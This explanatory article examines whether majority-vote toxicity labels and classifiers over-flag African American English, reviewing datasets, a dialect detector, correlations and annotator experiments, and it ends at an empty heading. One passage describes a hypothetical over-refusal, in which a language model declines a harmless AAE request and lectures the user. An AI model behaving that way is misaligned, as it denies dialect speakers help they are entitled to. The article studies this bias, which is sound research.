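# Dialect bias in majority-vote toxicity labels

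## How toxicity labels are made, and what a non-standard variety is

A toxicity label is a category, such as offensive, abusive or hateful, that people assign to a text, usually to train software to recognise similar texts. Websites use this software to moderate comments, and language model developers use it to clean training data and check their models' output. Since at least 2019, researchers have argued that these labels overstate the toxicity of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. The same concern applies to other varieties that lack official prestige.

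Speakers of African American English (AAE) understand both "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" as harmless, as the linguist Arthur Spears explained in a 1998 chapter on so-called obscenity in African American speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran Spears's examples through Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, and the greeting "Wussup, n*gga!" scored 90%. Neither of the standard counterparts, "I saw him yesterday" and "What's up, bro!", scored above 7%.

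In the AAE sentence, "his ass" refers to the man, much as "him" does. Hieber (2026), in *The Ass Camouflage Construction*, lists the sentence among examples that linguists have recorded, and adds that most varieties of American English have borrowed this construction or something like it from AAE. According to Jones and Hall's post *LSA talk preview*, Spears explains the usage by saying that "ass" and a few other words have lost their obscene sense in AAE. Jones and Hall (2019), in *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English*, make the general point that obscenity is relative to a variety, and that outsiders can wrongly apply the manners of one variety to another. The greeting is a more disputed example. Jones and Hall hold, with most linguists who work on AAE, that the form ending in "-a" is a different word from the slur, but they also quote a polemic by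 H. Lewis Smith, who argues that the new ending changes only the pronunciation. A reader who agrees with Smith can reject the greeting as an example and still accept the sentence about yesterday.

Four short texts illustrate such errors but prove little about how often they happen. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the scores correspond neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators, the people who judge texts for a dataset, so a score of 95% does not mean that 95 people in 100 would object. The scores are also old. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Hartmann and colleagues still count AAE among the kinds of language that Perspective over-flags,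 though the studies they cite for this date from 2019 and 2021. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to repeat the test.

A bad score shows that something went wrong, but not where. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, what procedure they followed or where the texts came from, so Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell which of these produced the disparity. Investigating the cause further requires looking at datasets whose construction is documented, and at the language in them.

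### A variety with its own grammar

In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, recognised AAE, under the name Ebonics, as the language of many of its Black students. The linguist Rickford (1997) reports in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* that people responded online by calling AAE "lazy English" and "fractured slang". By contrast, the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), declared AAE systematic and rule-governed, like every natural variety of speech, and called the description "broken English" incorrect and demeaning.

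One rule of AAE is that speakers use an uninflected "be" for habitual actions, so "he runnin" means that he is running now and "he be runnin" means that he usually is. Standard American English (SAE), the socially dominant variety in the United States, needs an adverb to make that distinction. AAE speakers may also leave out "is", but within limits. *Black English for Lawyers*, a primer for the legal profession, notes that "She tall" is grammatical and "I tall" is not.

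Pronunciation has similar limits. AAE speakers can drop the last consonant of "test" or "hand", which might look like carelessness, but they keep the "t" in "pant". Rickford explains that a speaker may drop the second of two final consonants only if the vocal cords vibrate for both (as in "nd") or for neither (as in "st"). In "nt" they vibrate only for the "n", so the "t" stays.

Outsiders who do not know a dialect's rules can misread a sentence that contains no rude words. Rickford presented "She bin married", with the stress on "bin", to 25 white and 25 African American people from various parts of the country, and asked whether the woman was still married. She is, because stressed "bin" marks a state that began long ago and continues. The question was answered correctly by 23 of the African American respondents and 8 of the white respondents. This was a small, informal test of comprehension,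 and it provides no direct evidence about ratings of offence. But the result makes it plausible that someone paid to judge AAE tweets may not know what some of them mean. *Black English for Lawyers* describes a higher-stakes case from 2015, in which a police transcript turned "I'm fitna be admitted", meaning "I'm going to be admitted", into "I'm fit to be admitted".

Many African Americans do not speak AAE, and some speak it as a second variety. Rickford finds its features more common among working-class speakers and adolescents, and in informal talk. He also notes that some Southern white dialects share some of these features. Sap and colleagues note that people often write AAE on social media to signal a cultural identity, which is why so much of it appears in datasets made from tweets.

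A non-standard variety is a form of a language that has its own regular grammar and vocabulary but lacks the official prestige of the standard. That prestige has social and historical causes. *Black English for Lawyers* describes the choice of a standard dialect as mostly historical accident, citing Standard German, which owes much to Martin Luther's sixteenth-century Bible translation. The same is true of varieties other than AAE. Jones and Hall, for example, point to a Scots English word whose force outsiders can misjudge.

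### From tweet to label

Toxicity labels depend on how dataset makers word their questions to annotators. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition, so a mild swearword that would drive nobody away could count as toxic. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 0.5 and "yes" is 1, AAE tweets averaged 0.33 on the first question and 0.55 on the second before the researchers gave workers any information about dialect.

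Toxic tweets are rare in a random sample, so researchers often find them by searching for keywords. Thomas Davidson's team, whose 2017 dataset is among the most widely used, started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary, and ended with 24,783 tweets. Annotators judged 77% of them offensive and a further 6% hate speech, so the dataset does not represent ordinary conversation. Word lists also catch innocent text. For example, HateBase includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees". The risk is larger for AAE. Jones and Hall read 10,000 tweets containing the "-a" form of the n-word and found none that used it as a slur, so a search for that spelling would bring in a lot of friendly talk. It would also miss AAE tweets without such words, and anyone who studied the dataset would see AAE mainly through its most contentious vocabulary.

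Annotators then judge the texts. Davidson's team collected at least three judgements per tweet and sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive, or neither. In 2018, Antigoni-Maria Founta's team had five crowdworkers label each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Perspective's annotators also judged only the text, with no information about who wrote it or to whom.

People who label toxicity often disagree. In the study by Sap and colleagues, two workers who judged the same tweet gave the same answer 76% of the time on whether it could offend anyone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which the statistic κ corrects for. κ is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.48 for the first question and 0.30 for the second.

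Most software for classifying text requires one label per text, so the votes have to be combined, usually by keeping the answer that most annotators gave. Sap and colleagues did this with Davidson's data and dropped the tweets that ended in a tie.

Finally, researchers train a classifier, a program that predicts the label from the words, and hold some tweets back to test it. Sap and colleagues used 73% of each dataset for training, 12% to decide when to stop training, and 15% for testing. The same annotators label the test tweets under the same instructions, so high accuracy means that the classifier reproduces their judgments. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about benchmarks derived from Jigsaw's annotation scheme, where agreement shows that a classifier follows the scheme but not whether the scheme captured toxicity.

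### One tweet, five votes

Five annotators, A to E, decide whether the invented tweet "My cousin be late every Sunday, I'm leaving his ass next time" is offensive. A, C and D answer yes, and B and E answer no. A dataset can store the result in three forms.

| Form | What the dataset keeps |
|---|---|
| Individual labels | A: offensive; B: not offensive; C: offensive; D: offensive; E: not offensive |
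| Soft label | 0.6 offensive, 0.4 not offensive |
| Majority label (or hard label) | Offensive |

If *n* annotators vote and *n<sub>k</sub>* of them choose category *k*, the soft label gives each category the share *n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*, and the majority label is the category with the largest *n<sub>k</sub>*. That category can have less than half the votes. With four categories, as in Founta's scheme, two votes out of five are enough if the other three categories get one vote each.

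Suppose that B and E are in-group annotators, meaning that they speak the variety in which the tweet is written, here AAE, and that the others do not. Someone who has only the majority label cannot distinguish this tweet from one that all five annotators found offensive. The soft label shows that two of the five disagreed with the majority, but not which two. With the individual labels and a record of who speaks AAE, a researcher could see that the two people best placed to understand the tweet both thought it harmless. That would still be only two people's opinion, and AAE speakers also disagree among themselves.

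### What counts as an error

Label bias is a difference in labels between varieties for text that says the same thing and is meant the same way. If the AAE tweets in a dataset did contain more insults, annotators would be right to mark more of them as toxic. The correlation between AAE and toxic labels that Sap and colleagues report is therefore a reason to look for bias, but does not demonstrate it. When they compare how often classifiers flag each group, they acknowledge assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of the norms around profanity.

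The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that a classifier marks as toxic. A classifier that marks 40 of 200 non-toxic AAE tweets and 10 of 200 non-toxic SAE tweets as toxic has a false positive rate of 20% for AAE and 5% for SAE. Over-flagging means marking non-toxic text as toxic more often in one variety than in another, as this classifier does with AAE.

In practice, though, the majority label usually determines which tweets count as harmless, so biased labels can hide some of the wrongful flagging they cause. If annotators had wrongly labelled another 50 harmless AAE tweets offensive, and the classifier flagged those too, the researcher would count them as 50 correct detections. The reported rate would be 20% (40 out of 200), when the true figure is 36% (90 out of 250).

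The counterpart in language models is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. For example, a user might ask in AAE for help writing a text message to a cousin who is running late and receive a lecture on respectful language.

### The four-link claim

With these terms the argument about toxicity labels comes apart into four claims, each of which leans on the one before.

1. Annotators mark harmless text in AAE and other non-standard varieties as toxic more often than equivalent text in the standard.
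2. The majority rule fixes this error in place, because it discards the dissenting answers that might have exposed it.
3. Classifiers trained on majority labels learn the error and over-flag these varieties.
4. Aligned language models, which developers have trained further to be helpful and avoid harm, inherit the error. It could reach them through classifiers that filter their training text, or through reward models (models trained on human preferences, whose scores steer the training), and it could surface as over-refusal.

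Bias in labels, in classifiers and in language models each needs its own evidence. A classifier could over-flag AAE even if every label was fair, because the keyword search used to collect its training data had returned AAE mostly in insults. A language model could serve AAE speakers badly because it saw little AAE in training, even if no toxicity labels were involved. Classifiers have, however, been used in developing language models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to help evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Dialect bias in Perspective could therefore have affected those models, but her account doesn't show how much it did.

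## Do existing datasets label African American English as too toxic?

The first of the four claims is that annotators mark harmless AAE as toxic more often than equivalent standard text. The best-known evidence comes from Sap and colleagues, who analyzed two Twitter datasets, one from Davidson's team and one from Founta's. They estimated how closely each tweet's wording resembled AAE and found that, in both datasets, tweets with higher estimates were more often labeled toxic. Whether this amounts to bias depends on how the estimate works and on what else differs between the tweets.

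### How the dialect detector works

Twitter users do not record which dialect they write in, so Sap and colleagues needed software to guess it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) had described a suitable detector in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. It learns the vocabulary of AAE from the places people tweet from. Blodgett and colleagues started with 2013 tweets that included a location, looked up the racial make-up of the surrounding census block group (an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people), and averaged it over each user's tweets. They removed retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

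A neighbourhood says little about any single tweet, so the model also uses the words. It has four topics, one for each census category in use (non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian), and a topic is simply a list of how probable each word is. The model treats every tweet *m* by user *u* as a mixture θ<sub>m</sub> of the four topics:

θ<sub>m</sub> ~ Dirichlet(α π<sub>u</sub>), with α = 10

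π<sub>u</sub> is the make-up of the places the user tweets from, and α sets how closely a tweet's mixture tends to follow it. For each word in a tweet, the model draws a topic from θ<sub>m</sub> and then draws the word from that topic's list. To infer the topics from the tweets, the software repeatedly reassigns every word in the collection to a topic, given the current assignments of all the others, until the lists settle. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can get a low AAE share if it has no words typical of AAE.

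After training, the detector can score a tweet without its location. A tweet's AAE score is the estimated share of its words that come from the African American topic. For a tweet of one word, this is the word's probability under that topic divided by the sum of its probabilities under all four topics. One distinctive word can decide the score of a short tweet. A word that is ten times as common in the African American topic as in each of the others scores 10/13, or 0.77, on its own. Adding a second word that is equally common in all four topics raises the score to about 0.89 under the update rule that Blodgett and colleagues published, because the model tends to assign neutral words to the same topic as the words around them.

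Blodgett and colleagues checked the model against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African American topic as outside it, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common among users with strongly AAE-like vocabulary as among users with strongly white-aligned vocabulary. The model does pick up AAE, but it ignores word order, so it cannot tell habitual "be" from any other "be". It also does not identify anyone's race. When Sap and colleagues ran it on tweets by people who had reported their own race, its scores correlated with being African American at only 0.21. A low correlation is partly to be expected, since many African Americans do not write AAE on Twitter.

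Swearing is a more serious problem for this question. Blodgett's team found respelled swearwords such as "axx" and "bxtch" among the words most typical of the African American topic. The same words can therefore raise a tweet's AAE score and get it labeled "offensive".

### The correlations

Sap and colleagues measured the association with Pearson's *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation, 1 when their plotted values lie exactly on an upward-sloping line, and −1 when the line slopes downward.

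| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE score | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's (2017) | Offensive | 0.420 | 77% |
| | Hate speech | −0.057 | 6% |
| | None | −0.414 | 17% |
| Founta's (2018) | Abusive | 0.355 | 27% |
| | Hateful | 0.141 | 5% |
| | Spam | −0.102 | 14% |
| | None | −0.307 | 54% |

In a linear relation, resemblance to AAE accounts for about 18% of the variation (*r*²) in the "offensive" label in Davidson's data and 13% in the "abusive" label in Founta's. That is a lot for a property that should be irrelevant in itself. For the hate labels, the share is 2% or less, and in Davidson's data the correlation is negative. Resemblance to AAE is therefore associated mainly with the milder toxic labels, which fits poorly with the common claim that annotators mistake AAE for hate speech.

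The annotation instructions may explain some of this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, report that the 2017 annotators were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context rather than any single word, however offensive. That would have kept many friendly uses of a slur out of the hate speech category. The "offensive" category was wider. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, interpret it as covering any text with profanity, harmful or not. An annotator who understood it that way would have been right, under the scheme, to mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive. The label would still mislead anyone who later treated "offensive" as a synonym for "toxic", but the category would be more at fault than the annotator.

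### Why a correlation does not measure bias

Label bias, as a difference that remains when content and intent are the same, can be written as a formula. Let *Y* be 1 if an annotator marks a text as offensive and 0 if not, *V* the variety, *C* what the text says and *I* what its author means by it. For a given content *c* and intent *i*, the bias is

b(c, i) = E[Y | V = AAE, C = c, I = i] − E[Y | V = SAE, C = c, I = i]

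where E is the expected label, that is, the share of annotators in the pool who would mark the text. A value of 0.3 means that 30 more annotators in 100 object when the same thing appears in AAE. The definition is relative to a pool of annotators, and a different pool could show a different bias on the same tweets.

A correlation compares all the AAE tweets in a dataset with all the SAE tweets, whatever they say. The difference between the two averages has two parts:

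E[Y | AAE] − E[Y | SAE] = Σ P(c, i | AAE) · b(c, i) + Σ [P(c, i | AAE) − P(c, i | SAE)] · E[Y | SAE, c, i]

The sum that contains *b* is the average bias. The other sum reflects the mix of texts, and it can be large even if every annotator treats the two varieties the same way. Two invented datasets show the difficulty. In both, annotators mark 90% of the insults in each variety as offensive.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
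|---|---|---|
| Insults among AAE tweets | 60% | 20% |
| Insults among SAE tweets | 20% | 20% |
| Harmless AAE tweets marked offensive | 10% | 50% |
| Harmless SAE tweets marked offensive | 10% | 10% |
| All AAE tweets marked offensive | 58% | 58% |
| All SAE tweets marked offensive | 26% | 26% |

With equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, the correlation between variety and label is 0.32 in both datasets. The correlation therefore doesn't distinguish Dataset 1, which has no label bias, from Dataset 2, where label bias accounts for the whole gap between the varieties.

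If tweets in the two varieties were equally toxic on average, the part of the gap that comes from the mix would be close to zero. Sap and colleagues assume they are equally toxic but don't test it. The assumption is reasonable for Twitter as a whole, and Davidson and colleagues even expect racist language to be more common in white-aligned tweets, because African Americans are so often its targets. But even if the assumption holds for Twitter, it may not hold in a dataset collected by searching for offensive words.

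### Keyword sampling

Davidson's team took its search terms from HateBase, which lists slurs and swearwords alongside words such as "yankees". If the AAE tweets were mostly collected through swearwords, while the SAE tweets included a good deal of baseball talk, annotators would rightly mark the baseball talk as harmless, and AAE would correlate with "offensive" partly because it was being compared with baseball talk. There is slight evidence of this in a simple word-counting model that Sap and colleagues trained on the dataset, in which "yankees", "bird" and "charlie" counted against a hate speech label.

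Such effects can be very large. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied a Twitter dataset by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy that contains many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. They trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. This could happen even if annotators had labeled every football tweet correctly. Sap's team also computed AAE correlations for that dataset (0.168 for sexism, −0.117 for racism) but urged caution because two accounts had written 70% of the sexist tweets and one account had written 99% of the racist ones.

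Founta's data offers a partial check on whether keyword sampling explains the correlation, because it began as a random sample of tweets. Founta and colleagues then added tweets that contained HateBase terms and had negative sentiment, because they estimated that at most 3% of tweets are abusive. Wiegand and colleagues call this boosted random sampling and count it among the methods closest to a random draw. If keyword sampling fully explained the correlation, it should be much weaker in Founta's data than in Davidson's, but it is only somewhat weaker, at 0.355 against 0.420.

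That weakens the sampling explanation but doesn't rule it out. The two teams used different labels, and the added tweets came from the same lexicon. Two "-a" forms of the n-word rank second and fifth in Wiegand's list of the words most closely tied to abuse in Founta's data. A correlation for the randomly drawn tweets alone would be more informative, but Sap's analysis gives one figure for the whole corpus.

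### Swearwords

People whose tweets resemble AAE do use certain contentious words more often. Davidson and colleagues sorted users with Blodgett's detector, then compared 1.1 million tweets by those with strongly Black-aligned language with 14.5 million by those with strongly white-aligned language. The "-a" form of the n-word appeared in about 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "b*tch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The comparison is partly circular because the detector relies partly on such words to sort users, although averaging over all of a user's tweets reduces the effect of any one word.

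Swearwords also predict toxic labels better than dialect does. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) merged the "hateful" and "abusive" labels in Founta's data into one toxic label and left out spam. The toxic label correlated at 0.67 with the presence of swearwords that do not refer to a social group, and at 0.41 with the AAE score.

These two numbers allow a rough calculation. If AAE were linked to toxic labels only through swearing, and the relations were linear, then

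r(AAE, toxic) = r(AAE, swearing) × r(swearing, toxic)

so the AAE score would have to correlate with swearing at 0.41/0.67, or about 0.61. That would be a strong link. With a weaker one of 0.3, for example, a correlation of about 0.29 between AAE and toxic labels would remain after one had allowed for swearing. Swearing could thus explain the whole association only if it tracked the AAE score very closely, and a detector that itself responds to swearwords makes that easier.

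Sap's team removed all tweets containing a given word, recomputed the correlations, and repeated this for every word in the vocabulary. Almost all the correlations remained. Removing tweets with "ass" or "bitch" slightly lowered the correlation for "abusive", and removing tweets with "fucking", which is not typical of AAE, raised it. The test rules out any single word as the cause of that correlation, but not profanity in general, because each round left in tweets with other swearwords.

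Even if swearwords fully explained why AAE is labeled toxic more often, that would not show that the labels are fair. "I'll cuss him out" is hostile in either variety, and if a dataset's AAE texts contain more such hostility, more of them should be labeled toxic. But in "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" is the AAE way of saying "him". Statistically controlling for swearing treats these two cases alike, so it removes real differences in hostility along with the bias that the definition is meant to capture.

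Annotators also seem to react to swearwords in standard English. One likely error that Zhou's team list in Founta's data is a tweet whose author wished to be less annoying and wrote "I even piss myself off". If annotators penalise profanity in every variety of English, this creates a dialect bias wherever AAE uses a swearword for something that SAE expresses without one.

### Grammar or word choice

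If annotators disliked AAE itself, its grammar alone should lead them to label tweets as toxic. Harris's team examined this indirectly by training one classifier on Davidson's data and another on Founta's, and applying both to 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. They then searched for phrases from four categories to find tweets with characteristic AAE grammar.

| Tweets | Number | Offensive (Davidson's labels) | Abusive (Founta's labels) |
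|---|---|---|---|
| All AAE tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Auxiliary verbs ("we was", "finna") | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspect markers ("he be", "I been") | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Preverbal markers ("ain't", "they done") | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Sentence structure ("don't never") | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

The differences were tiny, and word choice mattered far more. Harris and colleagues took about 6,000 tweets with swearwords and used software to replace the swearwords with milder words of similar meaning. The share of tweets that the first classifier marked as offensive fell from 96.18% to 64.07%. The share that the second classifier marked as abusive fell from 67.77% to 51.04%, and the share it marked as hateful fell from 27.89% to 5.50%.

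The comparison doesn't establish that the bias against AAE users comes entirely from vocabulary and not from grammar. All 50,000 tweets had high AAE scores, so the table compares AAE tweets only with each other, and Harris's team call for a direct comparison with SAE grammar. The phrase list also includes "gonna" and "wanna", which speakers of most varieties of English write. Harris's team could use only the tweets from Founta's dataset that were still online. Abusive tweets made up 9% of these, compared with 27% of the corpus that Sap's team analysed. A classifier's output is also only indirect evidence about the human labels it was trained on.

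The 64% that remained after the replacements is also hard to interpret. It is more than twice the rate for AAE tweets in general, which might suggest that something other than swearing contributed. But in a hand check of 50 tweets, only 78% had lost all their swearwords and kept their meaning, and some replacements were still rude ("butt" for "ass"). Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the replacement experiment and confirmed that toxic classifications fall, but found that the size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of replacement words, so the direction of the result is more dependable than the 32-point drop.

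*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube text and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias against AAE expressions after the study controlled for grammar, word categories and meaning. The interviews are especially useful because nobody collected them by searching for slurs. The word categories came from LIWC, a commercial dictionary, and Harris's team had found that the swearword list in its 2007 edition lacks many words that AAE speakers use. If later editions have the same gap, some of the remaining effect could come from profanity that the control missed. This study also measured software scores, so it provides only indirect evidence about the dataset labels.

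### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs account for most of the small positive correlation between AAE and "hateful" labels in Founta's data. When Sap and colleagues removed the tweets with "n*gga" or "n*ggas", the correlation fell from 0.141 to 0.047. The much larger correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.376, so these words explain none of it.

Jones and Hall found no slurs among the "-a" forms they read, which suggests that most of those hate labels were wrong. The counts from Davidson and colleagues also fit the view that the two spellings are different words. The "-er" form appeared in about 0.005% of the Black-aligned tweets (61) and 0.004% of the white-aligned ones (555), while the rate of the "-a" form differed fifteenfold between the two groups.

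### Comparing the same message in two varieties

A direct test of label bias would show some annotators a message in AAE and others the same message in SAE, then compare their answers. Neither Sap's correlations nor Harris's replacements do this. Sap's team also ran a priming experiment, but it kept each tweet's text the same and varied whether workers were told its dialect. Workers who were told the dialect rated the tweet less offensive.

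Zhou and colleagues came closer, using software as both translator and annotator. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations from Spears's chapter and asked it to put AAE tweets from Founta's data into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers then read 50 of the changed tweets and agreed on average with 84% of the changes. If that rate holds for all 954, about 800 of the toxic labels, roughly one in ten, were wrong. With the new labels, the correlation between AAE and toxicity fell from 0.41 to 0.35.

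The estimate could be off in either direction. The classifier was trained on the original labels, so it probably missed errors that it shared with the annotators. But translation can also make a message more polite, as when GPT-3 turned "if you fuck with this" into "if you like this". Equally gentle paraphrases of toxic SAE tweets might have changed some of their labels too, but Zhou's team relabelled only AAE tweets, so the experiment has no such baseline. The team warns against using the method in practice because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE. They recommend using translation pairs written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or know it well.

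### Three hard cases

One tweet quoted by Harris and colleagues reads "Nah you my n*gga bruh". Between friends, an SAE speaker might say "No, you're my friend, man", and few annotators would object to that. If the AAE version is labeled offensive and the standard version is not, the difference is bias under the definition. A reader who agrees with H. Lewis Smith that the word is the slur will reply that the two sentences differ in content, and the definition cannot settle that dispute.

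The harder problem is that annotators saw the words without knowing who wrote them. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the "-a" form of the n-word is fifteen times as frequent in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones, but there are thirteen times as many white-aligned tweets. The two groups would therefore contribute similar numbers of tweets containing this form, about 25,000 Black-aligned and 22,000 white-aligned. An annotator who assumed that every such tweet came from an AAE speaker would often be wrong about the author. If Jones and Hall are right, though, the annotator would seldom be wrong about the intent, which the definition depends on.

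The AAE sentence "You be lying to everybody, you a clown" is as insulting as "You're always lying to everyone, you're a clown", and a toxic label is correct for both. Treating every toxic label on AAE as an error would leave the targets of such messages unprotected, and Harris's team point out that Black women, disabled people and LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community. Bias is still possible in these cases. If 95% of annotators objected to the AAE version and 80% to the other, the definition would give a bias of 0.15, although the majority label would be right for both.

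Finally, Harris's team worry that some tweets the detector would count as AAE come from people outside the community who imitate the variety, often inaccurately. If such a tweet is friendly and annotators mark it as toxic because of its AAE features, the label is still biased against AAE, even though it harms someone who doesn't speak it. The definition does not apply to tweets that imitate AAE to ridicule its speakers, because the choice of variety is part of their meaning and no SAE version has the same content.

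The detector also makes clear mistakes. For example, Zhou and colleagues print "oh fucking hell take a day off man" as an AAE tweet, though nothing in it is distinctive of AAE. Random mistakes would weaken the correlation between dialect and toxic labels, but mistakes caused by swearing strengthen it, because the same tweets get both high AAE scores and toxic labels.

### How much of the correlation is bias

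The evidence of bias is strongest for the "hateful" label in Founta's data, where most of a small correlation comes from a word that people seldom use there as a slur. For "offensive" and "abusive", whose correlations of 0.42 and 0.35 are often quoted, some of the association is very probably bias, but these studies don't show how much. Relabelling by Zhou's team suggests that bias accounts for about a seventh of the correlation in Founta's data, though this is a rough figure from a method without a control group. The true share could be much larger if much of the profanity in these AAE tweets is as harmless as "his ass". Finding out would require people who know AAE to judge what the tweets mean. Davidson's data is even less suitable for an estimate, because of how its creators collected the tweets and because its "offensive" category may have been meant to include harmless swearing.

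## Which annotators give the higher ratings, and why

If annotators mark harmless AAE as toxic too often, it could be because they don't know what the words mean in AAE, or because they do know but dislike the variety or the people who speak it. They may also not know who is speaking to whom, which can decide whether a word is an insult.

Annotators who don't understand AAE have to judge a sentence by the words they recognise, and "I saw his ass yesterday" contains a rude word. If misunderstanding causes the higher ratings, people who know AAE should give harmless AAE lower toxicity ratings than people who don't, whatever either group thinks of Black Americans. Misunderstanding can also lower ratings, because a reader who doesn't understand an insult won't object to it.

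If annotators give higher ratings because they disapprove of the dialect, ratings should rise with annotators' racial prejudice, or with their belief that there is one correct English. If the cause is missing context, AAE speakers and other annotators might give similar ratings, since nobody can tell from "Wussup, n*gga!" alone whether a friend or a hostile stranger wrote it.

| Cause | Who rates harmless AAE higher | Effect of explaining the words | Effect of identifying the author as Black |
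|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | People unfamiliar with AAE | Lower ratings | Little, unless it hints at the meaning |
| Disapproval | People who dislike AAE or its speakers | Little | None, or higher ratings |
| Missing context | Possibly everyone | Little | Lower ratings |

### The priming experiment

In 2019, Sap and colleagues tested whether telling annotators a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race changes their ratings. They drew 1,351 tweets from Davidson's and Founta's datasets, covering different dialects and toxicity labels, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of the three conditions had its own workers, five of whom rated each tweet. The control group (110 people) saw only the tweet. The dialect group (143) also saw which dialect Blodgett's detector had assigned to it. The race group (81) saw the author's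 likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. About 75% of the workers were white.

The table gives the answers for AAE tweets, in percent, and their mean on the scale from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes").

| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you? | Control | 60.6 | 12.5 | 26.9 | 0.33 |
| | Dialect | 64.0 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 0.30 |
| | Race | 67.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 0.25 |
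| Offensive to anyone? | Control | 32.3 | 25.1 | 42.5 | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 44.1 | 22.7 | 33.1 | 0.44 |
| | Race | 41.4 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 0.44 |

Both kinds of priming significantly reduced the mean rating for "offensive to anyone", but only race priming significantly reduced it for "offensive to you". Even after priming, more than half of the answers to the "anyone" question were "maybe" or "yes". Some of these answers were probably right, since the sample included tweets labelled toxic and nobody had independently established which tweets were harmless.

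The primed workers learned the dialect or the author's race, but their instructions also explained that some words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and named "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE. The race group also saw solved examples, including "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", which was marked as not toxic. The workers therefore received guidance on vocabulary, information about the author and a strong hint about the answer the researchers expected. Any of these could have lowered the ratings, so the experiment cannot separate misunderstanding from missing context.

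Sap and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Such workers would have the most reason to give lower ratings when the screen mentions the author's race and the question is about their own reaction, and this is the only condition in which personal ratings fell significantly. But missing context could also explain this result, because the race label gives more direct information about the author than the dialect label does.

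The drop in ratings on the "anyone" question under both kinds of priming is harder to explain this way, because saying that a tweet might offend somebody else does not make a worker look prejudiced. The hint in the instructions could still explain the drop. A better test would give the vocabulary lesson and the label to separate groups of workers.

The experiment provides some evidence against open disapproval as the main cause. If most workers had disliked Black authors and been willing to show it, identifying the author as Black should have raised the average rating, but the average fell. Workers could have concealed their disapproval, though, and the average could have fallen even if a minority gave higher ratings.

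The published comparison covers only AAE tweets, so it does not show whether the extra instructions also made workers more lenient towards SAE. In the race condition, 81 workers supplied about 6,755 ratings, an average of more than 80 each. Ratings by the same person tend to be alike, and an ordinary t test does not account for this, so the very small p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

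Later papers sometimes cite this work for claims it did not test. For example, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) credits it with finding that annotators unfamiliar with AAE are more likely to label it racist, but Sap and colleagues never measured how well their workers knew AAE.

### Attitudes and ratings

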